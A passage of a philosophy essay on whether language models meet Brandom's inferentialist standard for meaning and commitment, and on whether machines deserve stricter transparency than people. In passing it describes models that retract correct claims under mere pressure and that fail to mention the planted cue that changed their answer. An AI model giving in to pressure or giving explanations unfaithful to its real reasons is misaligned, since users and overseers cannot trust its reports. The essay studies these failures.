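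Brandom distinguishes three versions of his theory. The weak version says only that meaning requires inferential connections. The strong version, which he holds, says that these connections are enough for meaning, as long as they include when to apply a word in response to what one perceives. "Hyper-inferentialism" says that connections between sentences are enough by themselves. Arai and Tsugawa, in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), suggest that a model trained only on text may fit the hyper version but not the strong one, while a model that also takes images could fit the strong one. In the stop sign example, an image classifier can respond to the sign but infer nothing from it, a text-only model can discuss stop signs but not recognise one, and a vision-language model can do both.

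Brandom's standard also requires practical know-how, not feelings or a particular kind of brain. He explains that, for Sellars's purposes, a living creature and an artefact that merely respond reliably don't differ in any way essential to knowledge. Both fail the standard because they can't use what they detect as a reason for anything. If a machine can use what it detects as a reason, it is hard to see what else in this part of the theory would exclude it.

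Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, thinks that language models remain outside the space of reasons because following a rule is more than behaving as the rule requires. Sellars makes the same distinction by pointing out that if a regular pattern were enough, thunder would be following a rule when it comes after lightning. Sambrotta argues that children learn a language from people who treat them as answerable for what they say, while models learn which words tend to go together. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but he calls this a simulation of assertion.

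That argument moves rather quickly from how a model learned to what it learned. "It only predicts the next word" describes the training task, and Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue that neither this slogan nor the one about "stochastic parrots" implies a fundamental limit on what such a model can do. They add that this doesn't show anything positive about current models either. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) similarly find that the usual arguments, which explain a model's behaviour without appealing to a mind, are not decisive. A description of a child's learning as changing connections between brain cells wouldn't mention norms, but nobody concludes from this that children don't follow any.

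In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) raises an objection that doesn't depend on how models learn. He argues that making a claim means holding a position among other people, who can challenge and penalise the speaker. If she had no right to make the claim, she bears the consequences. In his view, language models hold no such position. Readers decide whether a model's output is correct, and people answer for what happens if they rely on it. Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show otherwise, however capable the model, because holding this position is not an ability.

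It follows that what the model lacks is something outside it. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems could qualify under future institutions, so in principle a model might qualify after a change in laws and customs, with no change to its weights. Similarly, a teenager's signature on a contract may not bind her until she turns eighteen, though her brain is much the same the day before her birthday as the day after.

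Brandom's requirement has two parts, which people normally meet together. When the driver says "That's a stop sign", her claim is logically connected to other claims, and she also commits herself to it. A good vision-language model handles the connections well, at least for familiar things like road signs, but it is more doubtful whether it commits itself to what it says. If a user points out that a sign is a prop, the model will usually agree and correct itself, but it may repeat its original claim in a new conversation unless the software has stored the correction. A driver who has learned that the sign on her street is a prop still knows it the next day, and her neighbours can hold her to it.

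Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied Brandom's standard to one short answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He found the answer coherent, but the model didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing claims. One answer to a political question is weak evidence about anything else. A more informative test for images would challenge a correct label twice, once with a good reason, such as the film crew, and once with only "Are you sure?" A person or model that responds to reasons should withdraw the label only when given the good reason, while one that withdraws it both times is responding to pressure.

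Some positions fall in between. Belshaw takes the title of *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it."* from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that theories of meaning have different requirements for counting something as a speaker, so a model could meet one theory's requirements and not another's. That seems right about the word "speaker", and perhaps about "concept" too. But whether a model has a particular ability, such as working out what follows from a sign being a prop, doesn't depend on how we define these words.

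Even a model that fully met Brandom's standard would show only that it can justify its labels. In the tests with planted cues, models that could discuss a picture fluently often didn't mention the mark that had changed their answer.

### Is there a double standard?

These distinctions matter in practice because regulators have to decide what to require of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) are sceptical of worries about opaque algorithms. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, they review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent other people are.

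Zerilli and colleagues' positive proposal is close to the distinction between justifying an action and describing its cause. When people justify what they do, they refer to beliefs and goals, and nobody expects a judge to describe the state of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues call this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They argue that algorithms should give roughly this kind of explanation, and that regulators shouldn't generally prefer explanations of a system's internal workings.

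This is a reasonable limit on how detailed an explanation has to be. But a judge's reasons do more than make her decision intelligible. A higher court can overturn the decision if they are bad, and lawyers will quote them back to her in the next similar case. The reasons constrain her even if they don't fully describe how she made up her mind. A sentence that a language component attaches to a classifier's label may not constrain the classifier at all. For the sentence to give people what the judge's reasons give them, someone would have to check that the label changes when the stated reason no longer holds, which means examining the system's workings or at least experimenting on it. So requiring both explanations to achieve the same thing can mean asking for more evidence about the machine.

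In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill presents Zerilli and colleagues as arguing that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that the concern that it should be more transparent is therefore mistaken. Hill rejects this argument because two things can be equally opaque in very different ways, and he thinks this difference is what worries people about AI.

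People can get by without an explanation of each other's vision partly because they see in similar ways. Drivers can't say exactly how they recognise a stop sign, for example, but people know roughly when drivers are likely to miss one, such as in fog, late at night or while holding a phone. Traffic engineers and other drivers plan for those failures. By contrast, before Eykholt's team tested stickers on stop signs, hardly anyone would have guessed that they could make a classifier misread the signs.

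Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should sometimes meet a higher standard of transparency than people. They give two arguments for this double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which it applies. They think their arguments bear on what to require of automated transport.

There are other good reasons to hold cars to a higher standard than drivers. A manufacturer may install the same network in a million cars, and all of them may misread a particular sign, whereas a driver's mistake affects only the car she is driving. The network is also much easier to investigate. An engineer can run it on ten thousand altered stop signs overnight and record every activation, while a person would get bored after fifty and her brain can't be inspected in the same detail. It is fair to ask for more information about the network because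 more is available.

However, transparency can reduce accuracy, as it did in De Santis's concept bottleneck models. Hinton's remark has force because, if an opaque system would kill fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road until someone could explain it would lead to more deaths. He would instead judge systems by how they perform, but that depends on testing them in the right conditions, and nobody will think to test a classifier on wooden poles without first suspecting that it relies on the grey post.

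People sometimes want reasons for purposes other than predicting errors. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know whether the grounds were fair, and may have a right to know, even if the system is accurate. A driver has no similar need to ask why her car stopped at a stop sign, but she may after a crash, when a court asks both what the car reacted to and what it was required to do at the sign.
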